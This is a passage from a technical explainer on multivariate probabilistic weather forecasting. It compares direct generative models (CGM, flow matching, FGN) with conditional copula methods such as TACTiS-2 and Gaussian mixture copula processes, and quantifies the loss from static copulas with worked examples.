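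5. **Sum.** Add the deviations to the mean component to get one joint sample, and repeat from step 2 for the next.

For wind speed, a final step replaces each value u with log(1 + exp(u)), so the forecast wind speeds are always positive. This turns −1 into 0.31 and leaves 5 almost unchanged at 5.01. A rainfall version would need a different final step that can output exactly zero, so that dry weather has a positive probability.

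The noise decoder creates the dependence between stations because it computes all their deviations from the same ten values. If a high z1 raises the temperature at two stations, their forecasts rise together, as in the linear example. The decoder is nonlinear, so the effect of z1 can vary with cloud cover or any other input. Its deviations also need not average zero, so it can correct biases left by the mean module. This may be why the mean module can be so simple. *Generative Machine Learning Methods for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasting* (Chen, 2025) reports that a nonlinear mean module gave only slightly better forecasts.

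Training adjusts all three modules together:

1. Take a batch of 64 past days, with their predictors and observations.
2. For each day, draw 50 noise vectors and run the model on each, which gives 50 joint samples.
3. Calculate the energy score of these samples against that day's observations, and average it over the batch.
4. Calculate how the average would change with each weight in the model, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
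5. Continue with the next batch, and stop when ten passes through the data have brought no further improvement.

The calculation in step 4 works because the noise does not depend on the weights, so with the noise vectors fixed, each sample and the score are smooth functions of the weights. The score's allowance for spread would be zero if all 50 samples were identical, which discourages the model from ignoring the noise. Because the energy score is strictly proper, training moves the model towards the true joint distribution given the predictors, as far as the model's structure and the training data allow.

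Eight years of daily forecasts provide only about 2,900 training cases. For temperature at 20 stations, the published design implies nearly 90,000 weights in the noise decoder alone, while EMOS with a Gaussian copula would need 80 coefficients and 190 correlations. Early stopping prevents overfitting, and training usually ends after about 20 passes through the data.

Chen found almost no difference between normal and uniform noise, or between 10 and 50 noise values. Raising the learning rate tenfold had more effect, slightly improving the temperature forecasts but worsening those for wind speed. It also sometimes made training for wind speed unstable, probably because of the step that keeps wind speeds positive.

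### Why ten copies are pooled

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data yield different models. Chen and colleagues therefore train the CGM ten times and take five samples from each copy, for a total of 50. They also tried other splits, from one copy with 50 samples to 50 copies with one sample each. The energy score improved with more copies, but going from ten to 50 improved it by less than 1% in most cases and took five times the computation. Nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between training runs rather than from the random draws from a trained model.

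The form of the energy score explains why pooling helps. The average distance from the pooled samples to the observation is simply the mean of the copies' average distances. The spread, however, now includes distances between samples from different copies. These distances are on average at least as large as those within a copy, because

E‖X − Y‖ ≥ ½ E‖X − X′‖ + ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

for any two distributions, where X and X′ are independent draws from one and Y and Y′ from the other. Apart from sampling noise, the pooled forecast therefore never scores worse than the copies do on average, whatever the observation, and the gain grows with their disagreement. The extra spread also represents a real uncertainty, since 2,900 cases do not determine the model exactly.

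### Adversarial networks and normalizing flows

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid the missing likelihood by training two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability d that a sample is real. With predictors included, the two networks pursue opposite goals in

min over g, max over d: E[log d(x, y)] + E[log(1 − d(x, g(x, z)))].

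Meteorologists have used GANs for short-range rain forecasts and cloud-cover maps, but GANs are hard to train because the objective of each of their two networks changes as the other improves. A generator may also cover only part of the distribution, which is called mode collapse. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) illustrates this with a generator that captures the main features of one variable but misses those of another, and notes that there is no definitive sign that training has finished.

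In 2015, two groups replaced the discriminator with the maximum mean discrepancy, a fixed formula for the distance between generated and real samples. The energy distance, from which the energy score derives, is a special case. The CGM follows this approach and adds predictors, which the original moment matching networks lacked.

Normalizing flows restore the likelihood by restricting g. The noise must have as many components as the output, and g must be invertible in z. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

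log p(y | x) = log φ(z) − log |det ∂g/∂z|, with z = g⁻¹(y; x),

where φ is the density of the noise. The linear example is a small normalizing flow if b ≠ 0. Its inverse is z1 = y1 and z2 = (y2 − a·y1)/b, and its determinant is b, so that

log p(y1, y2) = log φ(y1) + log φ((y2 − a·y1)/b) − log |b|.

Many flows make each output depend only on its own noise value and earlier ones, so that the Jacobian determinant is a simple product. These flows can be fitted by maximum likelihood, but their layers must be easy to invert.

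### Flow matching

Flow matching also moves noise towards the target distribution, but in many small steps. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis, 2025) applies it to temperature and wind gusts at 122 stations in western Europe. Its model, FMAP, forecasts how far the observations will deviate from the ensemble mean.

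For each training example, they take an observed vector of deviations, y₁, and a vector of standard normal noise, y₀, of the same length. They also draw a time s between 0 and 1. The point

y_s = (1 − s)·y₀ + s·y₁

lies on the straight line from the noise to the observation, and the velocity along this line is y₁ − y₀. A network v receives the point, the time and the predictors x, and training minimises

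L = E‖v(y_s, s, x) − (y₁ − y₀)‖².

Many lines pass through or near the same point. Since the mean minimises squared error, the network learns the average velocity of the lines there. These averages form a vector field, which gives a direction and speed at every point and time.

Suppose a single deviation is −1 or +1 with equal probability, depending on whether a front has passed. At the start, the average destination is 0, so the velocity at a point y is −y. Halfway through, the lines that reach y = 0.5 start either from noise of 0 and lead to +1, or from noise of 2 and lead to −1. Noise near 0 is much more common than noise near 2, so about 88% of these lines lead to +1. The average velocity there is about 0.5 upwards. Following the field therefore takes roughly half the noise values to each outcome, instead of taking them all to the mean.

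To generate a sample, Landry and colleagues start from noise and follow the velocity field in 16 steps, each adding one sixteenth of the current velocity. They then rescale the result to the typical error at that lead time and add the ensemble mean. At each step, the network calculates each station's velocity from the current values at all stations, so if two stations usually deviate in the same direction, a high value at one can raise the value at the other.

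FMAP does not use the members' ranks, so it can produce correlations that the ensemble lacks. It takes only the mean and standard deviation from the ensemble and learns the dependence from vectors of past observations. Two stations in one grid box have nearly the same ranks under ECC, but FMAP can learn from their records that they often differ. However, the mean and standard deviation do not show how the members vary together on a particular day. FMAP can therefore reproduce an unusual dependence in today's ensemble only to the extent that the other predictors indicate it. The CGM has the same limitation.

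Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from real data step by step, are closely related to flow matching. The choice between these families may matter less than the rest of the design. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results in global weather forecasting from a single framework, whether it used a diffusion model, stochastic interpolants (a relative of flow matching) or training on the CRPS.

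### Joint structure from a marginal loss

The success of training on the CRPS is surprising, since no univariate score measures dependence. Google DeepMind's global weather model FGN is a large-scale example. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) train it to minimise a weighted average of the CRPS over every location, variable and height. The model forecasts about 87 million values at a time, in six-hour steps up to 15 days ahead, and uses each step as input for the next. Training uses only two samples per case, which would halve the spread term in the usual CRPS formula, so they use a version that corrects for the small sample.

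In the linear example, the CRPS of y2 depends on a and b only through a² + b². The pairs (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) therefore have the same expected score at both stations, although they give correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8. Training on the CRPS does not favour any of these pairs, so any preference must come from the network's design.

In FGN, all the randomness in a forecast step comes from 32 noise values. The network uses them to rescale and shift its internal calculations, with the same noise and the same learned weights everywhere on the globe. Drawing new noise amounts to choosing a slightly different weather model and applying it to the whole world, which tends to change the forecasts for neighbouring places with similar weather in similar ways. To make their errors independent, the network would have to turn 32 shared numbers into millions of unrelated ones. Alet and colleagues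 tentatively suggest that, under these constraints, the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to model how they depend on one another.

This mechanism probably would not work for the CGM. Its decoder has separate output weights for each station, so a noise value could raise the forecast temperature at one station and lower it at a neighbouring one without increasing a marginal loss. The CGM needs the energy score to learn the dependence between stations.

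Alet and colleagues checked the joint structure by scoring quantities that depend on it. They compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind diffusion model that, unlike FGN, learns the joint distribution explicitly. The comparison used weather from 2023 and 56 ensemble members from each model.

| Quantity | FGN's average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Individual values | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across | 8.7% |
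| Maxima over the same areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, calculated from two wind components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

At lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's average forecast tracks for tropical cyclones were also about as accurate as GenCast's were at lead times one day shorter. FGN's shorter time steps explain part of this gain.

Better marginals also improve forecasts of area averages, so the table does not isolate the gain from modeling dependence. It does rule out errors that are independent from place to place, which would have made FGN's forecasts of area averages far too narrow.

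A second complication is that the last stage of training runs over up to eight successive steps. An incoherent weather map at the first step worsens the marginal forecasts at later steps, so the loss then contains indirect information about dependence. Alet and colleagues therefore also tested a single network of GenCast's size, trained on only one step. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of the individual values and generally did better on the joint measures, which is stronger evidence that the design itself produces the dependence.

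None of this guarantees a correct joint distribution. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each location could minimise every CRPS without capturing any spatial correlation. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, give another counterexample, in which the forecasts and the truth are sine waves with random phases. The distribution at any one point is the same whatever the wavelength, so forecasts with the right and wrong wavelengths have the same expected CRPS. FGN sometimes produces faint honeycomb patterns that follow its internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 noise values constrain it too tightly and force false correlations between nearby points.

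One remedy is to apply the CRPS to more than individual points. In the sine-wave experiment, scoring large, medium and small scales separately identified the correct wavelength. In ECMWF's machine-learned model, a two-scale CRPS reduced spurious small-scale variation without changing forecast skill. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) applies the CRPS to the wave components of regional fields as well as to their values.

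Training with a joint loss is another option, but it does not always help. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained the same model in three ways, using the CRPS, an energy score for the whole globe, or energy scores for small neighbourhoods plus a weak global term. The three versions had broadly similar skill, although in the tropics the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the global version somewhat worse.

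### What direct generation costs

Training ten copies of the CGM for 20 stations takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the ensemble. But each CGM works only for a fixed set of stations, so adding a station requires retraining. Global models need far more computation. Training each of FGN's four networks took about three days and 490 processor-days on Google's specialised chips.

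The methods differ in how much computation each forecast takes. The CGM and FGN produce a sample, or one time step of it, in a single pass through the network, while FMAP needs 16. Landry and colleagues found that cutting this to eight passes worsened the energy score by only 0.1%, but cutting it to four worsened it by 2.7%. FMAP needs less training, because one model covers all lead times and there is no need to train several copies and pool their forecasts.

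Training runs can also go wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the CGM occasionally did unusually badly on a set of stations. Pooling reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. One of FGN's networks produced several unstable forecasts during validation, which Alet and colleagues noticed only when they examined how the variation in its output was distributed across spatial scales. They discarded that network and trained a replacement from a different random start.

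Finally, direct models are hard to interpret. A forecaster can read the correlation matrix of a Gaussian copula. With a CGM, the forecaster can draw many samples and calculate their correlations for a given day, but cannot tell from these which predictor caused the correlations to change. A common test for neural networks is to shuffle one predictor among the forecast days and measure how much the score worsens. Chen and colleagues caution that such tests are not straightforward for generative models. If shuffling cloud cover worsens the energy score, for instance, the reason could be poorer forecasts of temperature at single stations, of the dependence between stations, or of both.

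## The middle position: copulas that depend on predictors

The Gaussian copula approach (GCA) uses the same correlation matrix every day. For the valley and hilltop stations, it would settle on a value somewhere between the overcast correlation of 0.8 and the clear-sky correlation of 0.28, which is wrong on both kinds of night. The fault here lies in the static copula. A forecaster could keep the separately calibrated marginals and let the copula change with the predictors x:

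H(z1, ..., zD | x) = C(F1(z1 | x), ..., FD(zD | x) | x).

This is the conditional form of Sklar's theorem. Every joint forecast from a direct generative model can be written this way, so separating marginals from dependence does not, in principle, exclude any joint forecast. The practical problem is to find a C that depends on x and is a valid copula for every x.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a generative network could learn a conditional copula in the second step, and cite earlier work by two of their team, Tim Janke and Florian Steinke.

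### Predicting a correlation matrix

The simplest conditional copula is a Gaussian one whose correlations come from a regression. Copulas are invariant to location and scale, as *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models* (2026) points out, so the regression needs no means or variances. For two stations, the formula

r(x) = tanh(β0 + β1·x)

always gives a correlation between −1 and 1. If x is cloud cover, from 0 for a clear sky to 1 for an overcast one, then β0 = 0.288 and β1 = 0.811 reproduce the correlations of 0.28 and 0.8. Half cover gives 0.6.

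To estimate the coefficients, the forecaster transforms past observations into standard normal values z1 and z2, as in GCA. The best coefficients maximise the sum over past days of the log copula density,

log c = −½ log(1 − r²) − [r²(z1² + z2²) − 2r·z1·z2] / [2(1 − r²)],

where r now differs from day to day.

With three or more stations, separate regressions for each correlation can predict values that are impossible together. Suppose they predict 0.8 for stations A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. Each value is possible on its own, but if each station has variance 1, together they give B + C − 1.6A a variance of −0.56. A valid correlation matrix must give every such weighted sum a positive variance.

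A Cholesky factorisation solves this problem. It writes the correlation matrix as R = L·Lᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The regression predicts unrestricted numbers w, and each row of L is then scaled to length 1:

row 1: (1, 0, 0)
row 2: (w21, 1, 0) / √(1 + w21²)
row 3: (w31, w32, 1) / √(1 + w31² + w32²)

Any real values of w give a valid correlation matrix. For example, w21 = 4/3 makes the second row (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the first two stations have correlation 0.8. The values 0.8 and 0.6 are the same a and b as in the linear generative model.

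In an additive model, each w is a constant plus a smooth function of each predictor, such as one curve for cloud cover and another for wind speed. Forecasters can plot these curves, which makes the model easier to interpret than a CGM. But w32 describes only the link between stations 2 and 3 that remains after accounting for station 1, so its meaning depends on the order of the stations. Unlike successive hours, stations on a map have no natural order.

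The main drawback is the number of values to predict. A correlation matrix for D quantities has D(D − 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 190 for 20 stations and 8,256 for the 129 wind stations in Lakatos's study. This may help explain why, as Chen and colleagues observe, forecasters have fitted joint distributions directly mostly in low dimensions or for problems with a special structure.

### Vine copulas

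A vine copula builds the joint dependence from copulas for pairs. For three stations with A as the link, its density is

c(uA, uB, uC) = c_AB(uA, uB) · c_AC(uA, uC) · c_BC|A(uB|A, uC|A),

where uB|A is the conditional probability of a value up to uB given uA, and likewise for uC|A. The pairs need not all have the same kind of dependence. One pair of stations might share its cold extremes but not its warm ones, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent.

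The pair copulas are also always consistent with one another. If all three are Gaussian, A has correlation 0.8 with both B and C, and p is the correlation between B and C after accounting for A, then the ordinary correlation between B and C is 0.64 + 0.36p. Since p lies between −1 and 1, this correlation lies between 0.28 and 1, so it can never take an impossible value such as 0. Each pair's copula can therefore depend on the predictors through its own regression.

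A vine still needs D(D − 1)/2 pair copulas, and a person or an algorithm must choose which pairs to link first. Vine models usually also assume that the copula of B and C given A does not depend on the value at A.

### Implicit generative copulas

A neural network can generate copula samples without a correlation matrix or a tree of pairs, but its outputs must have uniform marginals, not just lie between 0 and 1. If too many of the values for one station were near 0.5, converting them with the inverse of the station's marginal distribution function would make a calibrated temperature forecast too narrow.

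Janke, Ghanmi and Steinke (2021), in *Implicit Generative Copulas*, solve this by ranking the outputs:

1. Convert the training data for each quantity into ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Feed 200 noise vectors into the network, which returns 200 vectors with marginals of any shape.
3. Replace each output value with its scaled rank among the 200 values for that component.
4. Measure the energy distance between the ranked outputs and the ranked data, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

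The third step makes the marginals uniform whatever the network produces. However, a small change in an output usually leaves its rank unchanged, so ordinary ranks give no information about how to adjust the weights. During training, Janke and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation,

v_m = (1/M) · [½ + Σ_j 1/(1 + exp(−α(y_m − y_j)))],

where M = 200. Each term of the sum is close to 1 if y_j is well below y_m and close to 0 if it is well above, so a large α gives nearly the ordinary rank. After training, they draw a million samples to estimate the distribution function of each output, and use these functions to convert new samples.

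Janke and colleagues measured the squared difference between the learned copula and a reference copula. On simulated data from five-dimensional vine copulas, the network had a mean error of 0.070, against 0.209 for a vine with flexible pair copulas. The vine had a lower median error than the network (0.034 against 0.045), so a few very poor fits raised its mean. They think the fitting algorithm probably chose the wrong tree in those cases.

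On real data, two vine models had lower errors than the network for daily exchange rates of five currencies (0.25 and 0.28 against 0.38), but the network had a lower error for five measurements from a gamma-ray telescope (0.035 against 0.059). A similar network that only restricted its outputs to the unit interval had errors of 0.58 and 0.081 on the two data sets, which suggests that the ranking step matters.

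All of these copulas were static. Janke and colleagues propose adding predictors as inputs to the network or using them to rescale the noise, and the CGM later did both. But a conditional copula would have to rank samples within each day. Ranking samples from many days together would make the values uniform only on average, so the copula could still distort the marginal forecast on any given day. Ranking within each day would require a large set of samples for every training day, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that set's size.

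### Neural copulas for time series

Researchers who forecast general time series, such as electricity use or road traffic, have already built copulas that change with the inputs. *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) updates a Gaussian copula over time using a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and keeps a summary of its past. The copula's low-rank correlation structure describes each series with a few numbers instead of giving every pair of series its own parameter. With ten numbers per series, 1,000 series need 10,000 values rather than 499,500.

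The marginals in this model are the empirical distributions of past values. *TACTiS-2* (Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) objects that these are valid only if a series keeps the same distribution over time, and that a Gaussian copula is too strong an assumption.

TACTiS, which Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados introduced in 2022, makes both parts more flexible. Each marginal is a normalizing flow, an increasing function from the real line to the interval from 0 to 1, so it serves directly as a distribution function. The network sets its shape from the observed history and other inputs. The copula uses the chain rule of probability:

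c(u1, ..., uD) = c1(u1) · c2(u2 | u1) · ... · cD(uD | u1, ..., uD−1).

Each factor is a histogram on the interval from 0 to 1. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each piece of information, sets the bar heights from the history and the earlier u values. To sample, the model draws u1, then u2 given u1, and so on, and converts them to forecast values with the inverse marginals. The dependence need not be Gaussian, and it can change with any input.

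### Why TACTiS-2 fits the marginals first

This flexibility allows the copula component to mask errors in the marginals. Suppose a temperature follows a standard normal distribution, but the model's marginal component has a standard deviation of 2. About 82% of the PIT values then fall between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of 50%. A flexible copula component can learn this bunching and cancel the error exactly, so the joint density is correct even though both components are wrong.

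The same trick works for any increasing functions G1, ..., GD that serve as marginal distribution functions, with densities g1, ..., gD. If p is the true joint density, the model can set

c̃(u1, ..., uD) = p(y1, ..., yD) / [g1(y1) · ... · gD(yD)], with yi = Gi⁻¹(ui).

Multiplying c̃ by the densities g1, ..., gD gives back p, so the likelihood is the same as for the correct split. But c̃ has uniform marginals, and is therefore a copula, only if every Gi is the true marginal. Ashok and colleagues use this argument to prove that joint training has infinitely many invalid solutions. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, because we cannot use the data to tell the right split from the wrong ones.

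Samples from such a model still have the right joint distribution. But the forecaster loses the benefits of separation, because the marginal component is no longer a usable forecast and the copula component won't work with a better marginal. A Gaussian copula doesn't have this problem, since its marginals are uniform for every correlation matrix.

The original TACTiS handles the problem by training on random orderings of the variables and fixing the first factor at 1. When temperature comes first, the copula cannot correct the temperature marginal, so a standard deviation of 2 lowers the likelihood. Each variable comes first in some orderings, so all the marginals have to be right. But D variables have D! orderings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 variables, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

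TACTiS-2 replaces the random orderings with two stages:

1. Fit the marginals by maximum likelihood, as if the variables were independent. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the true marginals are the best solution.
2. Freeze the marginals and fit the copula to their PIT values, again by maximum likelihood. True marginals give uniform PIT values, so the best-fitting density is a valid copula.

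The marginals and the copula have separate encoders, the parts of the network that summarise the inputs, so fitting the copula in the second stage cannot change the marginals fitted in the first. Ashok and colleagues trace this two-stage approach to Joe and Xu's 1996 work on parametric copulas.

Ashok and colleagues compared TACTiS-2 with seven other methods on five data sets of 107 to 862 series each. Their main measure was the CRPS of the sum of all series, which reflects some of the dependence among them. TACTiS-2 was best on four data sets and the original TACTiS on the fifth. The average rank of TACTiS-2 was 1.9, against 2.4 for TACTiS, 3.8 for the model of Salinas and colleagues, and 5.0 to 5.4 for three direct generative models based on diffusion or normalizing flows. Training TACTiS took 2.2 to 6 times as much computation as training TACTiS-2.

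The TACTiS-2 paper also reports training the new architecture in a single stage, to check whether the gain came from the two stages or from the design. On the two data sets for which it details this test, single-stage training gave slightly better likelihoods than TACTiS but worse ones than two-stage training, and it took more computation than either. In theory a single stage can reach the same likelihood as two, so the advantage of two stages must come from an easier optimisation problem. This result is not evidence against the CGM, which has no separate marginals that could be wrong.

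### Gaussian mixture copula processes

The proof that TACTiS-2 learns a valid copula assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*, tested whether the learned copula is valid in practice. They drew samples from a set of marginals alone and from the same marginals joined by a TACTiS-2 copula, then measured how much the marginal distributions differed. A valid copula would leave them unchanged, but across four data sets the shift was 5 to 39 times what sampling noise would produce. Forecasters could undo the shift by keeping only the ranks of the samples, as COBASE does.

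A second inconsistency, which is harder to repair, arises because the TACTiS-2 copula depends on which quantities the user requests. Its joint forecast for temperature and wind can change when the user also asks for snowfall. When Klötergens and colleagues removed one quantity from the request, the joint forecast for the others changed by 11 to 70 times the sampling noise.

Their alternative, the Gaussian mixture copula process (GMCP), takes its copula from a weighted mixture of K multivariate normal distributions,

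f(z) = Σ_j π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j).

Writing f_n and F_n for the density and distribution function of the n-th component of z, the copula density is

c(u) = f(z) / [f_1(z_1) · ... · f_N(z_N)], with z_n = F_n⁻¹(u_n).

Dividing by the mixture's own marginal densities makes the copula's marginals uniform. A joint forecast takes five steps:

1. Compute the weights π_j from the past observations alone.
2. For each requested quantity, compute its means and standard deviations in the K normal distributions, together with a short feature vector v for each one.
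3. Scale each v to v/√(1 + ‖v‖²), and use the inner product of two scaled vectors as the correlation between the two quantities. With vectors of length one, for example, two quantities that both have v = 2 have correlation 4/5 = 0.8.
4. Pick one of the K distributions according to the weights, draw z from it, and convert each component into u_n = F_n(z_n).
5. Convert the u values into forecasts with the inverse marginals.

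The scaling in step 3 guarantees a valid correlation matrix. Removing a quantity from the request deletes its means, its standard deviations, and its row and column in each matrix, so the joint forecast for the remaining quantities stays the same.

The order of operations matters because a simpler model that averaged K Gaussian copulas could not represent two quantities that are rarely near their medians together. The density of a Gaussian copula at the centre of the unit square is 1/√(1 − r²), which is at least 1, so the average density there is also at least 1. GMCP can represent such quantities because its normal distributions can have different centres.

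A simulated pendulum shows the difference. The pendulum is released from a known height at an unknown time, so the forecaster knows the size and period of the swing but not its phase. The possible pairs of positions a quarter of a period apart form a ring with an empty centre, because a pendulum at the middle of its swing will be at one end a quarter of a period later. All copulas used the same frozen marginals. Compared with independence, GMCP improved the logarithmic score per forecast value by 1.88, the average of Gaussian copulas by 0.83, and a single Gaussian copula by 0.67.

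Klötergens and colleagues then used one climate dataset and three intensive-care datasets. They again gave every copula the same frozen marginals, and they rebuilt TACTiS-2 with an encoder suited to sparse data. The table shows the mean logarithmic score per forecast value over five splits of the data. Lower scores are better, and they can be negative because densities can exceed 1.

| Copula | USHCN (climate) | PhysioNet'12 | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
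|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | −3.969 | −0.442 | −0.505 | −1.819 |
| Average of Gaussian copulas | −4.078 | −0.728 | −0.779 | −2.080 |
| TACTiS-2, adapted | −4.254 | −0.732 | −0.780 | −2.053 |
| GMCP | −4.135 | −0.745 | −0.835 | −2.201 |
| GMCP, trained jointly with its marginals | −3.907 | −0.489 | −0.508 | −2.019 |

GMCP is more accurate than TACTiS-2 on the three medical data sets and less accurate on the climate data. Klötergens and colleagues suggest that a gap of about one standard deviation across the splits indicates a reliable difference, and only the gap on MIMIC-IV is close to that size. The two models are therefore about equally accurate, and GMCP's clearer advantage is its consistency.

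The average of Gaussian copulas achieved between 66% and 94% of GMCP's gain over independence. Dependence as unusual as the pendulum's evidently matters less in these records. All the copulas in the table vary with past observations, so the comparison shows the benefit of modelling dependence, not the benefit of letting it change.

The last row supports training in two stages. It uses the same architecture as the row above, but training everything together gave worse scores on all four data sets. On the climate data, joint training did worse than separately trained marginals with no copula. On PhysioNet'12, its scores also varied about 20 times as much between splits, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong.

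GMCP with separate training also beat three other jointly trained models on every data set. Another advantage of separate training is that forecasters can choose a different loss for the marginals. The marginals that Klötergens and colleagues trained on the CRPS had the best CRPS on three of the four data sets, and adding GMCP gave the best energy score on two.

### What the compromise costs

Conditional copulas let forecasters calibrate, check and replace each marginal separately, which is the main benefit of the two-step method. They also learn dependence from predictors, the main idea of direct generation, and can produce any number of samples. However, they are more complex than ensemble copula coupling, and they keep a restriction to continuous data that direct generation avoids. Ashok and colleagues note this restriction for TACTiS-2, which would need changes to handle rainfall because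 rainfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero.

Low-rank structures reduce the D(D − 1)/2 values to a few per quantity, but they cannot represent every correlation matrix. The GMCP experiments barely tested this limitation, because they used feature vectors of 16 to 128 numbers, while the average forecast covered between 3 and 20 values and the largest covered 85.

The amount of data may limit these models more than the number of parameters does. Each past day supplies only one vector of PIT values, so a model can learn how dependence behaves on clear nights only from nights that were more or less clear. The standard error of an estimated correlation r from n independent days is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. For r = 0.5, this is 0.014 with the 2,900 days in Chen and colleagues' training data, but 0.11 with 50 similar days. A regression does better than 50 days alone would allow because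 it shares information between different kinds of weather, but it still has to estimate more than a static copula does. Letting the copula depend on predictors improves the forecast only if the dependence changes by more than this added error.

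## When a separately fitted copula loses information

If the marginal forecasts are correct, there is an exact formula for how much a static copula worsens the logarithmic score when the true dependence changes with the predictors.

### The conditional version of Sklar's theorem

Andrew Patton published an extension of Sklar's theorem to conditional distributions in 2006. As *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016) states the theorem, every joint distribution given x splits into marginals and a copula that may depend on x, and any such marginals and copula together form a valid joint distribution. The conditional copula is unique if the marginals are continuous. Fitting the marginals first and the copula second therefore loses no information in principle, provided that they all condition on the same x.

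Standard EMOS can break this condition, because it predicts each station from that station's ensemble forecast alone. Suppose that tonight's standardized temperature at station B is 0.6x + 0.8e, where x is this morning's standardized temperature at station A and e is independent noise, both standard normal. A forecaster who ignores x issues a standard normal distribution for B every day. This forecast is calibrated over many days. But after mornings with x = 1, the temperature at B has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, so only 23% of the PIT values fall below 0.5.

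If the forecast for A does use x, no copula can join the two marginals into the correct joint distribution given x, because the marginal for B is already wrong given x. The function that would link them has non-uniform marginals, and Fermanian and Wegkamp call such a function a pseudo-copula. *Time and Space Varying Copulas* (2008) explains that pseudo-copulas are useful when each series is forecast only from its own history. Using an ordinary copula instead still yields a valid joint distribution, but not the distribution of the two temperatures given x. Giving every marginal model all the predictors that matter to it, including those from other stations, fixes the problem. Forecasters can check for missing predictors by grouping past days by a predictor and plotting a PIT histogram for each group.

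### What a static copula costs

Suppose every marginal is correct given the predictors X, and let U be the vector of PIT values. Each component of U is then uniform for every value of X, so it is independent of X. Nagler (2024) points out in *Simplified vine copula models* that the vector U can still depend on X. For example, on days when the weather at two stations varies together, their PIT values lie close to each other, and on other days they are scattered, although each station's values are uniform on both kinds of day.

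Two forecasts with the same marginals differ in logarithmic score only through the copula term, −log of the copula density. If c(u | x) is the density of the true conditional copula and k(u) that of a static one, the static copula's expected loss is

L(k) = E[log c(U | X) − log k(U)].

Let c̄(u) = E[c(u | X)] be the average of the conditional densities over all kinds of weather. Adding and subtracting log c̄(U) gives

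L(k) = E[log (c(U | X) / c̄(U))] + E[log (c̄(U) / k(U))].

Since c̄ is the density of U over all days, the last term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if k = c̄. The best static copula is therefore c̄, the average of the conditional copulas, which is a copula because an average of uniform marginals is uniform. The remaining term is the mutual information I(U; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about U. It does not depend on k, so choosing a different static copula cannot reduce it.

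*Partial and average copulas and association measures* (Gijbels, Omelka and Veraverbeke, 2015) proves that the copula of the PIT values equals the average conditional copula. *The partial copula* (Spanhel and Kurz, 2015) shows that this average minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the conditional copula. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) describes mutual information as the expected penalty for using an unconditional density where a conditional one is available. *Parametric Copula-GP model for analyzing multidimensional neuronal and behavioral relationships* (2020) uses mutual information to measure how much information a variable provides about the PIT values.

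Loss is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in the density at the observed outcome. If the predictors only distinguish two kinds of day, the mutual information cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Spanhel and Kurz show that the best static copula can change when squared distance replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They also show that when the true copula varies, combining a static copula with the correct marginals generally does not give the best joint score. Some incorrect marginals score better because they offset part of the copula's error. Fitting the marginals and a static copula together by maximum likelihood can therefore distort the marginals, even with unlimited data. Fitting the marginals first avoids this distortion.

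### An example with two kinds of night

Suppose the correlation between the temperatures at two stations is 0.9 on half the nights and 0.3 on the rest, and the predictors show which kind of night to expect. Each station has a 50% chance of frost every night. The static Gaussian copula with the best expected score has the average correlation, 0.6. Averaging the two copulas themselves gives a static copula that is not Gaussian and has a better expected score.

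| | Nights with r = 0.9 | Nights with r = 0.3 | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of frost at both stations | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Chance according to the static Gaussian copula | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chance according to the average copula | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Loss of the static Gaussian copula (nats) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Loss of the average copula (nats) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

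On a night with true correlation ρ, the expected log density of a Gaussian copula with correlation r is −½ log(1 − r²) − (r² − rρ)/(1 − r²). This averages 0.44 nats when r is the right correlation each night and 0.22 when r is fixed at 0.6, so the fixed Gaussian copula loses about 0.22 nats. The average copula's loss, which requires numerical integration, is the mutual information and measures the loss from ignoring the predictors. It is about three quarters of the Gaussian copula's loss, and the rest comes from the Gaussian copula having the wrong shape.

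A loss of 0.22 nats a night adds up to about 6.5 nats over a month, which typically gives a likelihood ratio of several hundred in favour of the conditional copula. On the weakly correlated nights, the static Gaussian copula scores slightly worse than assuming independence.

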